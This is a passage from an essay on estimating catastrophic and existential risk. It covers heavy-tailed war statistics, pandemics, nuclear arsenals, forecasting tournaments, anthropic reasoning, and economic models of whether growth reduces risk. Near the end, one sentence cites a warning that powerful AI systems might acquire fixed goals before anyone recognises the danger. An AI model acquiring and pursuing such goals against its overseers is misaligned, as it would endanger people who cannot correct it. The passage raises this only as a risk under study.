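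Suppose that over those 50 years safer roads cut road deaths to 600,000 a year, while the chance of the event doubles to 0.2 percent a year. Combined expected deaths rise from about 2.0 million a year to 2.2 million, although recorded deaths halve. Even at the doubled rate, there is a 90 percent chance that the event does not happen in 50 years. Someone who at first thought the two rates equally likely should, after 50 years without the event, give the lower rate only a 51 percent chance.

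This calculation avoids Crawford's objection to relying on tiny probabilities and unborn people, since 0.1 percent a year is not tiny and the possible victims are alive now. Its weakness is that the 0.1 percent is invented. Researchers can start with past disasters to estimate a real figure, but the largest disasters are too rare for a simple average to be reliable.

### Why past averages are too low

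Most adults are fairly close to average height, so a few hundred measurements give a good estimate of the average. The death tolls of wars and pandemics have a *heavy-tailed distribution*, in which a few enormous events account for most of the total. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Aaron Clauset (2019) imagines Americans' heights distributed this way, with the same average as now. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimeters tall. Anyone who measured a few hundred of them would almost certainly get an average that was much too low.

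Clauset found that the sizes of wars between states fit a *power law*, a heavy-tailed distribution. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−1.53). The chance that a war exceeds *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−0.53), so wars ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Each tenfold range of sizes therefore adds almost three times as much to the average number of deaths per war as the range below it. If there were no limit to how many people a war could kill, the average would be infinite.

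A milder example shows how far a past average can fall below the true one. Suppose that nine wars in ten kill 10,000 people, nine in a hundred kill 100,000, nine in a thousand kill 1 million, and so on up to 1 billion. Each size adds 9,000 deaths to the true average, which is about 54,000 per war. But a historian with data on 50 wars has a 60 percent chance of finding none that killed a million or more. The historian's average would then be around 18,000, a third of the true figure, even if every death had been counted correctly.

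A single event rarely accounts for much of everyday mortality. No one car crash, for example, kills a noticeable share of the year's road deaths, so a fall in the yearly total is good evidence that driving has become safer. A fall in war deaths, however, may mean only that no giant war has happened recently.

### Has war become less likely?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that almost every kind of violence has declined, from murder and torture to war. Part of his evidence was what the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the "long peace", the decades after 1945 without a major war between the great powers. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, replied that a few quiet decades are very weak evidence of a decline because wars are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous ones can account for most of the deaths. Pinker answered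 in 2012 that his book had discussed this pattern at length, and that he had described a past decline without promising it would last.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tested the idea on 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State. A power law fitted the largest conflicts well, but it implied an infinite average, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than are alive. They dealt with this by stretching the scale. If *L* is the smallest number of deaths they consider and *H* is the world's population, they replace a death toll *Y* with

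*L* − *H* ln[(*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)].

For a world population of 7.2 billion, the rescaling barely changes the death toll of a war that kills 1 percent of people. The toll of a war that kills half rises to about 5 billion, and the toll of one that kills everyone becomes infinite. The researchers could then fit an ordinary power law to the rescaled tolls and convert the result back into real deaths.

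They call the resulting average the *shadow mean*, because it includes the chance of wars larger than any that has happened. After adjusting for population growth, they found that wars in their data with more than 145,000 deaths killed 17.7 million people on average, while the shadow mean was about twice as high, at 36.9 million. The shadow mean changed little when they removed some of the data or used different historians' estimates. But it depends on assuming, with no larger war to check against, that the same curve continues far beyond the deadliest conflict in their data, which took place in third-century China and killed about 19 percent of the world's people.

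They also found that conflicts killing at least 5 million people were 93 years apart on average. The gaps varied enormously, so sixty years without such a conflict is no sign that the risk has changed.

As with road deaths, the comparison depends on what the deaths are divided by. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people, or 5.4 percent of the people then alive, while the Second World War killed about 73 million, or 3.2 percent. Pinker prefers to compare shares, which make the past look more violent. Cirillo and Taleb object that this inflates old conflicts, whose death tolls are also the least reliable. The true toll for An Lushan could be a tenth of that estimate. Yet the share better reflects an individual's risk and a civilization's ability to recover. Cirillo and Taleb found no reliable decline by either measure.

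In the paper, they conclude that the data support neither a change in the risk of war nor the absence of one. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) goes further and claims that the risk has not been decreasing. Their test doesn't support that claim, because it is too weak to detect a decline and so can't rule one out.

Clauset asked a narrower question, whether the wars since 1940 could plausibly have come from the same process as earlier ones. His test, first published in 2018, used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He counted the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated thousands of histories, keeping the years in which wars actually began but drawing their sizes at random from all 95 wars, so the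 underlying risk never changed.

Of these histories, 62 percent contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, so chance alone could easily have produced the long peace. Clauset calculated that the present pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it became statistically convincing. Even if no large war had happened after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since led to a war far above his threshold for a large war.

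The 62 percent may make the long peace look less unusual than it is, because it counts a quiet stretch whenever it occurs. People had a specific reason to expect a change after 1945, when nuclear weapons made war between great powers much more dangerous for those who started it. If 24 large wars were spread at random over the 181 years, there would be about a 10 percent chance of five or fewer in the last 64. That is weak evidence of a real change and doesn't meet the usual statistical standard. Clauset says he can rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one. If nothing has changed, he estimates a 43 percent chance that within a hundred years another war will cause at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

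People have mistaken a quiet period for a permanent change before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, quotes a Victorian writer who, in the century before the two world wars, thought wars were clearly becoming less frequent because his country had recently been at peace for nearly forty years.

Pinker's case is much stronger for murder than for giant wars. In western Europe the murder rate fell from tens per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one today, and murders are common enough for the trend to be measured reliably. The fall in everyday violence is therefore well established, but nobody can yet confirm that the risk of giant wars has fallen too.

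### Disasters, pandemics and weapons

Natural disasters kill far fewer people than they did a century ago. EM-DAT, an international disaster database, lists roughly half a million deaths a year in the 1920s and about 50,000 a year in the 2010s. The population more than tripled in between, so the death rate fell by about 97 percent. Most of the decline came from fewer deaths in droughts and floods, as countries became better at moving food and warning people. Earthquake deaths show no such clear decline, because a few disasters account for most of them. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake and tsunami killed about 227,000 people.

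We can infer little from this success about how well society would cope with the largest natural disasters. A warning system that saves a coastal town from a cyclone would help little against a volcanic eruption that ruined harvests around the world for several years, and modern society has not experienced such an eruption.

Covid-19 is a recent example of an event that outweighed the gains of ordinary years. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic, about as many as die on roads in twelve years. These *excess deaths* include people who were never tested and people who died because hospitals were full. Countries reported only about 5.4 million deaths from Covid-19 in those two years. Nobody could have used the long fall in deaths from infection before 2020 to predict when such a pandemic would come.

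But technology also limited the damage. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from Covid-19 in their first year of use. In 1918 doctors had no vaccine against the influenza that killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3 percent of the world's population. Covid-19 killed about 0.2 percent in two years. The share was smaller partly because medicine had improved and partly because the virus was milder, so the comparison can't show how much safer people would be against a virus as deadly as the one of 1918.

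Marco Marani and colleagues (2021), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, studied epidemics since 1600 and found that their sizes are heavy-tailed. They fitted a curve to these past epidemics and estimated the chance of a pandemic as severe as Covid-19 at about 2 percent a year. They also warned that the chance of extreme epidemics could triple in the coming decades as new diseases spread from animals to people more often. This projection assumes that more new diseases will lead to proportionally more large pandemics.

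Counts of outbreaks can't show whether that has begun. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* counts 1,185 epidemics from 1990 to 2019 and finds that they became more frequent in many poor and middle-income countries, but better laboratories and reporting would also raise the count. Cirillo and Taleb found the same problem with wars, which seem more frequent in the last 500 years mainly because historians know less about earlier ones. More small outbreaks also don't necessarily mean a higher risk of a very large one, since health workers may now contain them faster.

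People can measure the damage a nuclear war could do much better than they can measure the chance of one. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. This reduces the worst damage a nuclear war could do, although 12,000 warheads could still destroy every large city. Since 1986, China has expanded its arsenal; India, Pakistan and North Korea have built theirs; and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. Nobody can calculate the probability of war from these facts. The false alarms of the Cold War showed that people can fix each fault they find and still not know how close they came to war.

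There is no series of deaths from engineered pathogens from which to draw a trend. The clearest measurable change is in what laboratories can do. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. A generation earlier this would have been far beyond a small team. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could wipe out humanity, considers it likely that further breakthroughs will make even more devastating weapons possible. This is a reasonable judgment, but Hanson is still right that nobody has produced data showing small groups doing more and more damage. Greater ability raises the risk only if somebody uses it or makes a mistake with it, and defenses such as DNA screening are improving too.

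Natural disasters kill far fewer people than they once did and nuclear arsenals have shrunk, but more people can work with dangerous biology. Combining these measured trends into a single estimate of risk requires guesswork.

### Estimates of existential risk

In the best-known guess, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe between 2020 and 2120 at about 1 in 6. Ord considered the evidence and arguments for each danger and stated how likely he thought it was. He also estimated that the risk was about 1 in 100 in the whole twentieth century, and that the risk from natural disasters other than disease is about 1 in 10,000 per century. If these estimates are right, existential risk rose greatly during the same period in which everyday deaths fell fastest, though no one has measured that rise.

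The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, tried to collect such judgments more systematically. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people who, according to the institute, have been unusually accurate in predicting events a year or two ahead. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10 percent of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

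FRI could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it paid participants partly for predicting one another's answers. The idea is that careful people tend to reach similar answers, so someone who predicts those answers well has probably understood the evidence, though people can also agree because they share a mistake.

In FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the typical expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100. The typical superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The table compares the superforecasters' median estimates for each danger with Ord's, using a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI.

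| Danger | Catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
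| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

The last two columns aren't strictly comparable, because an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. But that difference can't fully explain the gap on engineered pathogens, where his estimate is 330 times the superforecasters'. Their estimates are closest on nuclear war, for which people have eighty years of history and a fair idea of what the weapons do. The AI experts gave AI a 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3 percent chance of causing extinction, several times the superforecasters' estimates.

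The superforecasters' 9 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.12 percent a year, close to the invented figure at the start of this section. A catastrophe today would kill at least 820 million people, so this risk amounts to about a million expected deaths a year, nearly as many as are caused by road crashes, one of the largest everyday dangers. The experts' 20 percent chance would more than double the expected deaths.

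Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. The result makes more sense if they looked for support for what they already believed, which is easier when the answer will come too late to embarrass anyone who was wrong.

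Both groups' numbers are also open to doubt. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts may have already been worried about extinction. The wording of a question can matter even more. When FRI surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them was probably much smaller, but FRI had not tested this. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* calls the measurement of these risks speculative, which seems fair.

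By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* adds that accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to how much long-run danger a person expected. The results therefore give no reason to trust either side's forecasts for 2100 more. Individual participants also did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change.

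Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. It did so that July. This may matter for the extinction estimates, because in a survey after the tournament the superforecasters raised their median estimate of extinction risk from AI from about 0.2 percent to 1 percent on the assumption that machines able to replace human workers would exist by 2070. Someone who now expects such machines sooner has a reason to move toward the higher figure. But underestimating how fast AI improves does not make a forecaster wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

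### The risk from nature

Human extinction from natural causes is the only risk in this subject that we can firmly bound using the past. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) apply reasoning similar to the 3/*n* rule to the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk from nature is almost certainly lower. If the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10 percent, so the true risk is probably lower than that too.

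This method covers natural threats that nobody has thought of, as well as known ones such as asteroids and volcanoes, as long as they were no less dangerous to early humans than they are to people now. If we count the whole genus *Homo*, which has survived for about two million years, the risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. This is consistent with the fossil record, in which *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and mammal species typically last hundreds of thousands of years or longer.

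No such limit applies to dangers that people have created. Our ancestors never faced nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so their survival is no evidence of how dangerous these are. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis as an example. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year alone was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes. Kennedy's odds and the one in a thousand are both guesses, but the example shows how easily the risk from a new danger could exceed the risk from all natural causes.

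Despite their other differences, Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates both imply that most of today's extinction risk did not exist in 1900. The superforecasters' 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 7,800 a year, roughly eleven times the probable upper limit on the risk from natural causes. Almost all of that 1 percent comes from human activity.

### Can survivors trust their own history?

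All reasoning from survival may be flawed, because nobody can observe an extinction in their own species' past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic shadow*, argue that people who estimate risks from past frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that can destroy all observers. Max Tegmark and Bostrom made a more extreme version of the argument in 2005. They wrote that if intelligent life always takes 4.6 billion years to appear, all observers will find that their planet has lasted that long, even if most planets are sterilized every thousand years.

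Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this effect could distort their limit, and in most of their models it changed the result by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that survived long enough to study their past would mostly have developed science unusually fast, so their histories would be shorter than humanity's. The limit fails only if science almost never develops early, which the researchers find implausible because some groups of early humans were making art more than 100,000 years before others.

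The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the effect makes essentially no difference, because long survival is evidence that the risk is low.

Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption may occur in any century and that half of such eruptions kill everyone. Geologists find five eruptions in the past 20 centuries, an observed rate of 25 percent, and want to know whether the true rate is 25 or 40 percent. If it is 40 percent, surviving worlds will on average have had eruptions in only 25 percent of centuries, because many worlds with more eruptions are gone. Among surviving worlds, a record of five eruptions is about 2.2 times as likely at the 40 percent rate as at the 25 percent rate, so the geologists might conclude that their record understates the true rate.

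But a world is much less likely to survive at the higher rate. The chance of getting through 20 centuries is about 7 percent if the true rate is 25 percent, and about 1 percent if it is 40 percent, so survival favors the lower rate by 6 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favor 25 percent by about 2.7 to 1. This is the same ratio as if the eruptions had been harmless, so the geologists can use the observed rate without correction.

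This argument requires people to treat their own survival as evidence, which others may dispute. In a large enough universe, somebody will survive somewhere however high the risk is, and those survivors will always find themselves alive. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who watches Earth but whose life doesn't depend on what happens there. The Martian would clearly count Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk, and Thomas thinks people on Earth should reason the same way. His case is persuasive for a danger that threatens one particular planet, though philosophers have not settled how people should reason from the fact that they exist.

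The answer matters less for the dangers that most worry existential-risk researchers. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of survivors to record it, so this selection effect barely distorts the histories of war and disease. The evidence on nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens is limited mainly because they are so new, and a Martian's evidence would be just as limited for the same reason.

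## Whether growing richer reduces catastrophic risk

If people can't learn from an existential catastrophe, the progress movement needs another reason to expect protection from one. Some economists think growth itself provides this protection, because richer people can afford more safety and also want more of it.

Aaron and Adam Wildavsky argue in their Econlib article that wealth reduces everyday risks: "A little richer is a lot safer." A rich country can build houses that survive earthquakes, keep spare hospital beds and import food after a failed harvest. The Wildavskys cite Peter Huber's claim that a 15 percent raise reduces risk for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

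Huber's comparison assumes that money makes people healthier, but illness also makes people poorer. David Cesarini and colleagues (2016), in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, separated the two effects by studying Swedish lottery players, whose winnings depended on luck. They found no sign that winning made adults live longer, and could rule out an effect one-sixth as large as the usual gap between rich and poor suggests. But Sweden already gives everyone good medical care, so this result is weak evidence about what happens when a country becomes rich enough to provide it.

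### Disasters in rich and poor countries

Matthew Kahn (2005), in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, compared deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths from them. He estimated that if income per person in a country of 100 million rose from $2,000 to $14,000, about 764 fewer people would die in disasters each year.

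Derek Kellenberg and Mushfiq Mobarak (2008), in the *Journal of Urban Economics*, found that deaths from floods, landslides and windstorms first rise as a country's income grows, then fall at higher incomes. One likely reason is that people move to coasts and riverbanks for work before their country can afford to protect them.

The effects of good government and income are hard to separate because rich countries usually have good governments. In January 2010 an earthquake in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people. The next month an earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy but killed about 500 people. Chile was roughly ten times as rich per person, but it also enforced strict building codes, and the Haitian earthquake was much closer to a crowded capital. Kahn found that democracies and countries with better institutions had fewer deaths. Nicholas Ambraseys and Roger Bilham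 (2011), in *Nature*, calculated that 83 percent of deaths from buildings collapsing in earthquakes over three decades occurred in countries that were unusually corrupt for their income.

Bangladesh greatly reduced deaths from cyclones while it was still poor. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there in 1970, and one of similar strength killed fewer than 5,000 in 2007. By then the government had built shelters and trained volunteers to warn villages. People became safer at a given income as well as by getting richer, which is the same pattern the Preston curve shows for life expectancy.

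This evidence concerns disasters that leave most of the world unharmed and able to help. It can't show that wealth would protect anyone if every country were hit at once. The argument that growth reduces the largest risks therefore rests mainly on theory.

### Why rich people pay more for safety

In *Life and Growth* (2016), the economist Charles Jones argued that as people grow richer, they value staying alive more relative to buying more things. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first, but an extra year lets her enjoy everything she owns.

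The argument depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, the benefit of one more dollar falls to half if γ is 1, and to a quarter if γ is 2. A common formula for well-being from consumption *C* is

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

where *C* = 1 is the level at which life is just barely worth living. Dividing well-being by the benefit of an extra dollar gives the value of a year of life in money. The table shows that value as a multiple of what the person consumes in a year.

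| | *C* = 10 | *C* = 20 | *C* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| γ = 1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| γ = 2 | 9 | 19 | 39 |

Suppose a person could pay to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a year of life. If γ is 2, she would give up about 0.9 percent of her consumption at her initial income and almost 4 percent after becoming four times as rich. If γ is 0.5, the same rise in income would hardly change the share, which could never exceed 0.2 percent however rich she became.

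When γ is high enough, a society that grows richer should therefore move effort from making more goods to keeping people alive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety" and notes that the share of spending that goes to health has risen, as Jones's model predicts. In the United States, health spending rose from about 5 percent of the economy in 1960 to about 18 percent today. But higher prices explain some of the increase, and patients buy health care for themselves, which is different from paying to prevent a pandemic that may never come.

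### A dangerous period that ends

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2019) applies this reasoning to human survival. It assumes that an economy produces consumer goods *C* and safety goods *H*, and that the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe is proportional to *C*^ε/*H*^β. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety goods reduce it. If ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, doubling both kinds of goods raises the risk by 7 percent. To keep the risk constant while consumption doubles, society would have to produce about 2.5 times as many safety goods.

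Aschenbrenner found that for moderate values of these exponents, the risk rises at first, while people are too poor to spend much on safety, and falls once they are rich. Economists call this pattern a *Kuznets curve*, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed it. Aschenbrenner summarized the hopeful case in *The Risks of Stagnation*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." But he also found that if consumption raises risk much more strongly than safety goods reduce it, nothing can prevent a catastrophe in the long run.

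According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the worst dangers probably come from new technology, not consumption. If so, spending less on consumer goods might do little to reduce them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a rewritten version of the paper, made technology the source of the danger. In their model, technology *A* sets the most that people could consume, and society chooses what fraction *x* of that to consume. It gives up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning profitable but dangerous products. The yearly risk, or *hazard rate*, is

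δ = δ̄*A*^α*x*^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of risk.

In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the risk doubles. If they keep their old consumption and use all the gains for safety, *x* falls by half and so does the risk. They can also consume 41 percent more and leave the risk unchanged. The last two choices exist because β is larger than α. If β were smaller, the risk would rise even if people used all the gains for safety.

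Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner then worked out how a planner would weigh consumption now against the chance of losing the future. At first, people are so poor that every bit of consumption matters, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the risk grows with technology. As people get richer, they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less, so the planner gives up more and more of it and the risk falls. The risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a typical estimate. But economists get such estimates from ordinary choices, and in this model the condition must hold for people much richer than anyone today.

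The researchers set today's risk at 0.1 percent a year and economic growth at 2 percent. In their model, the risk then peaks around 2050 at a little under 0.2 percent, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving from now on. The researchers chose some of the numbers to make the pattern clear, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

Faster growth helps in this model because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. Jumping ahead by ten years would skip ten years of risk at slightly more than 0.1 percent each, which would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. With the same figures, reducing the risk by a tenth in every future year would add almost 3 points.

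The example also requires society to give up roughly 70 percent of what it could consume a century after the risk peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because growth reduces risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. Someone who favors faster growth but opposes such regulation can't rely on this part of the argument.

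In the latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to trade one for the other. The result doesn't establish whether the world is now growing faster or slower than that. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, goes much further and says risk "is outrun". That would be bad advice if the world were already growing faster than the safest rate.

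### When no single planner is in charge

Each country chooses and pays for its own safety precautions, while everyone shares the benefit. Bostrom described the same problem with asteroid defenses. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and minister Andrew Leigh adds that companies profit from more powerful technology, whereas much of the benefit of safety research goes to their rivals and to people not yet born.

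If twenty equal countries each counted only the benefit to their own people, a rough calculation with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figures suggests that the turning point would come about a century later, when the risk had reached about 1.5 percent a year. Humanity's chance of survival would fall from 65 percent to a few percent. Growth would still make each country more careful eventually, so faster growth would help, but cooperation would help far more.

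Actual spending suggests that the real world is closer to this case than to the planner's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that people spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or about one dollar in every 850,000 of the world's income. They think this probably greatly understates the true effort, because it leaves out the consumption people forgo because of regulation and the many precautions that are also meant to prevent smaller disasters. Even a thousand times as much would be only about 0.1 percent of the world's income.

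The planner in these models also knows how large the risk is. In reality, people may recognize a danger too late. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), warn that this could happen if powerful AI systems acquired fixed goals before anyone realized that growth was making extinction more likely. Recognizing the danger may not be enough. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people who expect extinction have a reason to consume now, and so may invest less in preventing it.

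Faster growth can increase the total risk if safety improves with time rather than wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and, after 99 years, reduce the risk from any given technology to a ten-thousandth of what it was. If technology has become 10 times as powerful by then, the risk is a thousandth of its original level. If it has become 1,000 times as powerful, the risk is a tenth. The risk falls quickly enough on the slower path for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, but on the faster path a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

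Whether growth reduces catastrophic risk depends largely on what delays safety improvements. Growth helps if people already know how to protect themselves but can't afford to. But if scientists need years to understand a danger and governments need years to agree on rules, growth may only bring the danger sooner.

### Danger from having a technology or from inventing it

Nuclear weapons are dangerous every year that countries have them, which economists call *state risk*. An experiment that might create a deadly virus is dangerous when someone does it, which is *transition risk*. Jones's 2016 paper included a model of transition risk that he called "Russian roulette", in which each round of invention brings a small chance of disaster.

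Growing twice as fast halves the time people spend at each level of technology, but it may also make each year more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly risk depend on the speed of invention raised to the power ζ (zeta). The table shows the effect of doubling the speed without changing safety measures.

| | Yearly risk | Years of exposure | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0 (state risk only) | Same | Half | Half |
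| ζ = 1 (Russian roulette) | Double | Half | Same |
| ζ = 2 (haste adds danger) | Four times | Half | Double |

Inventing faster would add danger if, for example, laboratories had less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. It could reduce danger if one precaution covered several experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new outbreaks, which costs the same however many laboratories are working, whereas safety equipment has to be bought for each one. They find that good policy makes it more likely that faster growth reduces transition risk, but they admit that their model exaggerates how often precautions can be shared.

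Stopping technological progress permanently would prevent all the transition risk from future inventions, so it would be the safest choice if that were the only danger. But it would also leave people with their present weapons forever, and even a small yearly risk from those weapons would make a catastrophe almost certain eventually.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI. A pause stops the danger of training stronger models but not the danger of using existing ones, so its value depends on how much developers learn about safety in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, developers must cut the risk by a factor of 57, which takes at least 17 months if they use all their computing power for safety research. They have at most 30 months before a rival might overtake them. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, they would need 34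 months and would miss the deadline. Gan took the main figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

Jones weighed growth against the risk of extinction in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his basic example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and people can stop using it whenever they like. They should stop once a year of life is worth more than ten times what they consume in a year, because a 1 percent chance of losing it then outweighs the 10 percent gain. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times annual consumption. The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people grow richer. If γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If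 γ is 2, they should stop after four or five years, about 57 percent richer, with a risk of about 4 percent. Faster, please! notes his important exception, that people might reasonably accept more risk if AI could also help them live longer. Leigh reports that in Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), some versions of the model justify spending 1 percent of national income a year on prevention even if future generations are given no weight, and the main version justifies more than 8 percent. Jones compares this with the roughly 4 percent that he says was spent to limit deaths from Covid-19.

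### Defending against people

Evidence that wealth reduces deaths from natural disasters is a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because attackers look for the weakest target. When a rich country protects its airports, for example, terrorists can attack trains instead.

Growth can also help attackers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one used in vaccines, and nobody died. The cult had enough money but lacked the skill. If technology makes that skill easier to acquire, a future group could succeed with much less money.

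In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this would raise α, the exponent that measures how much technology adds to the risk. If α were 2.5 and β still 2, doubling technology would raise the risk by 41 percent even if people used all the gains for safety. People could hold the risk down only by cutting consumption further and further, which the researchers count as another way of destroying civilization. The speed of growth would then make no difference to whether civilization survived.

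Governments may not want to reduce the risk. One online commenter on a draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of being conquered can lead countries to pay for war and dangerous technology however rich they are. The United States was the richest large country in the world when it built about 30,000 nuclear warheads.

Money is most useful for defenses that work against any attacker. A rich country can clean the air in its public buildings and keep vaccine factories ready, and both would help against natural and engineered epidemics. It has no comparable defense against a large nuclear attack, so its safety from one depends mostly on its relations with nuclear powers.
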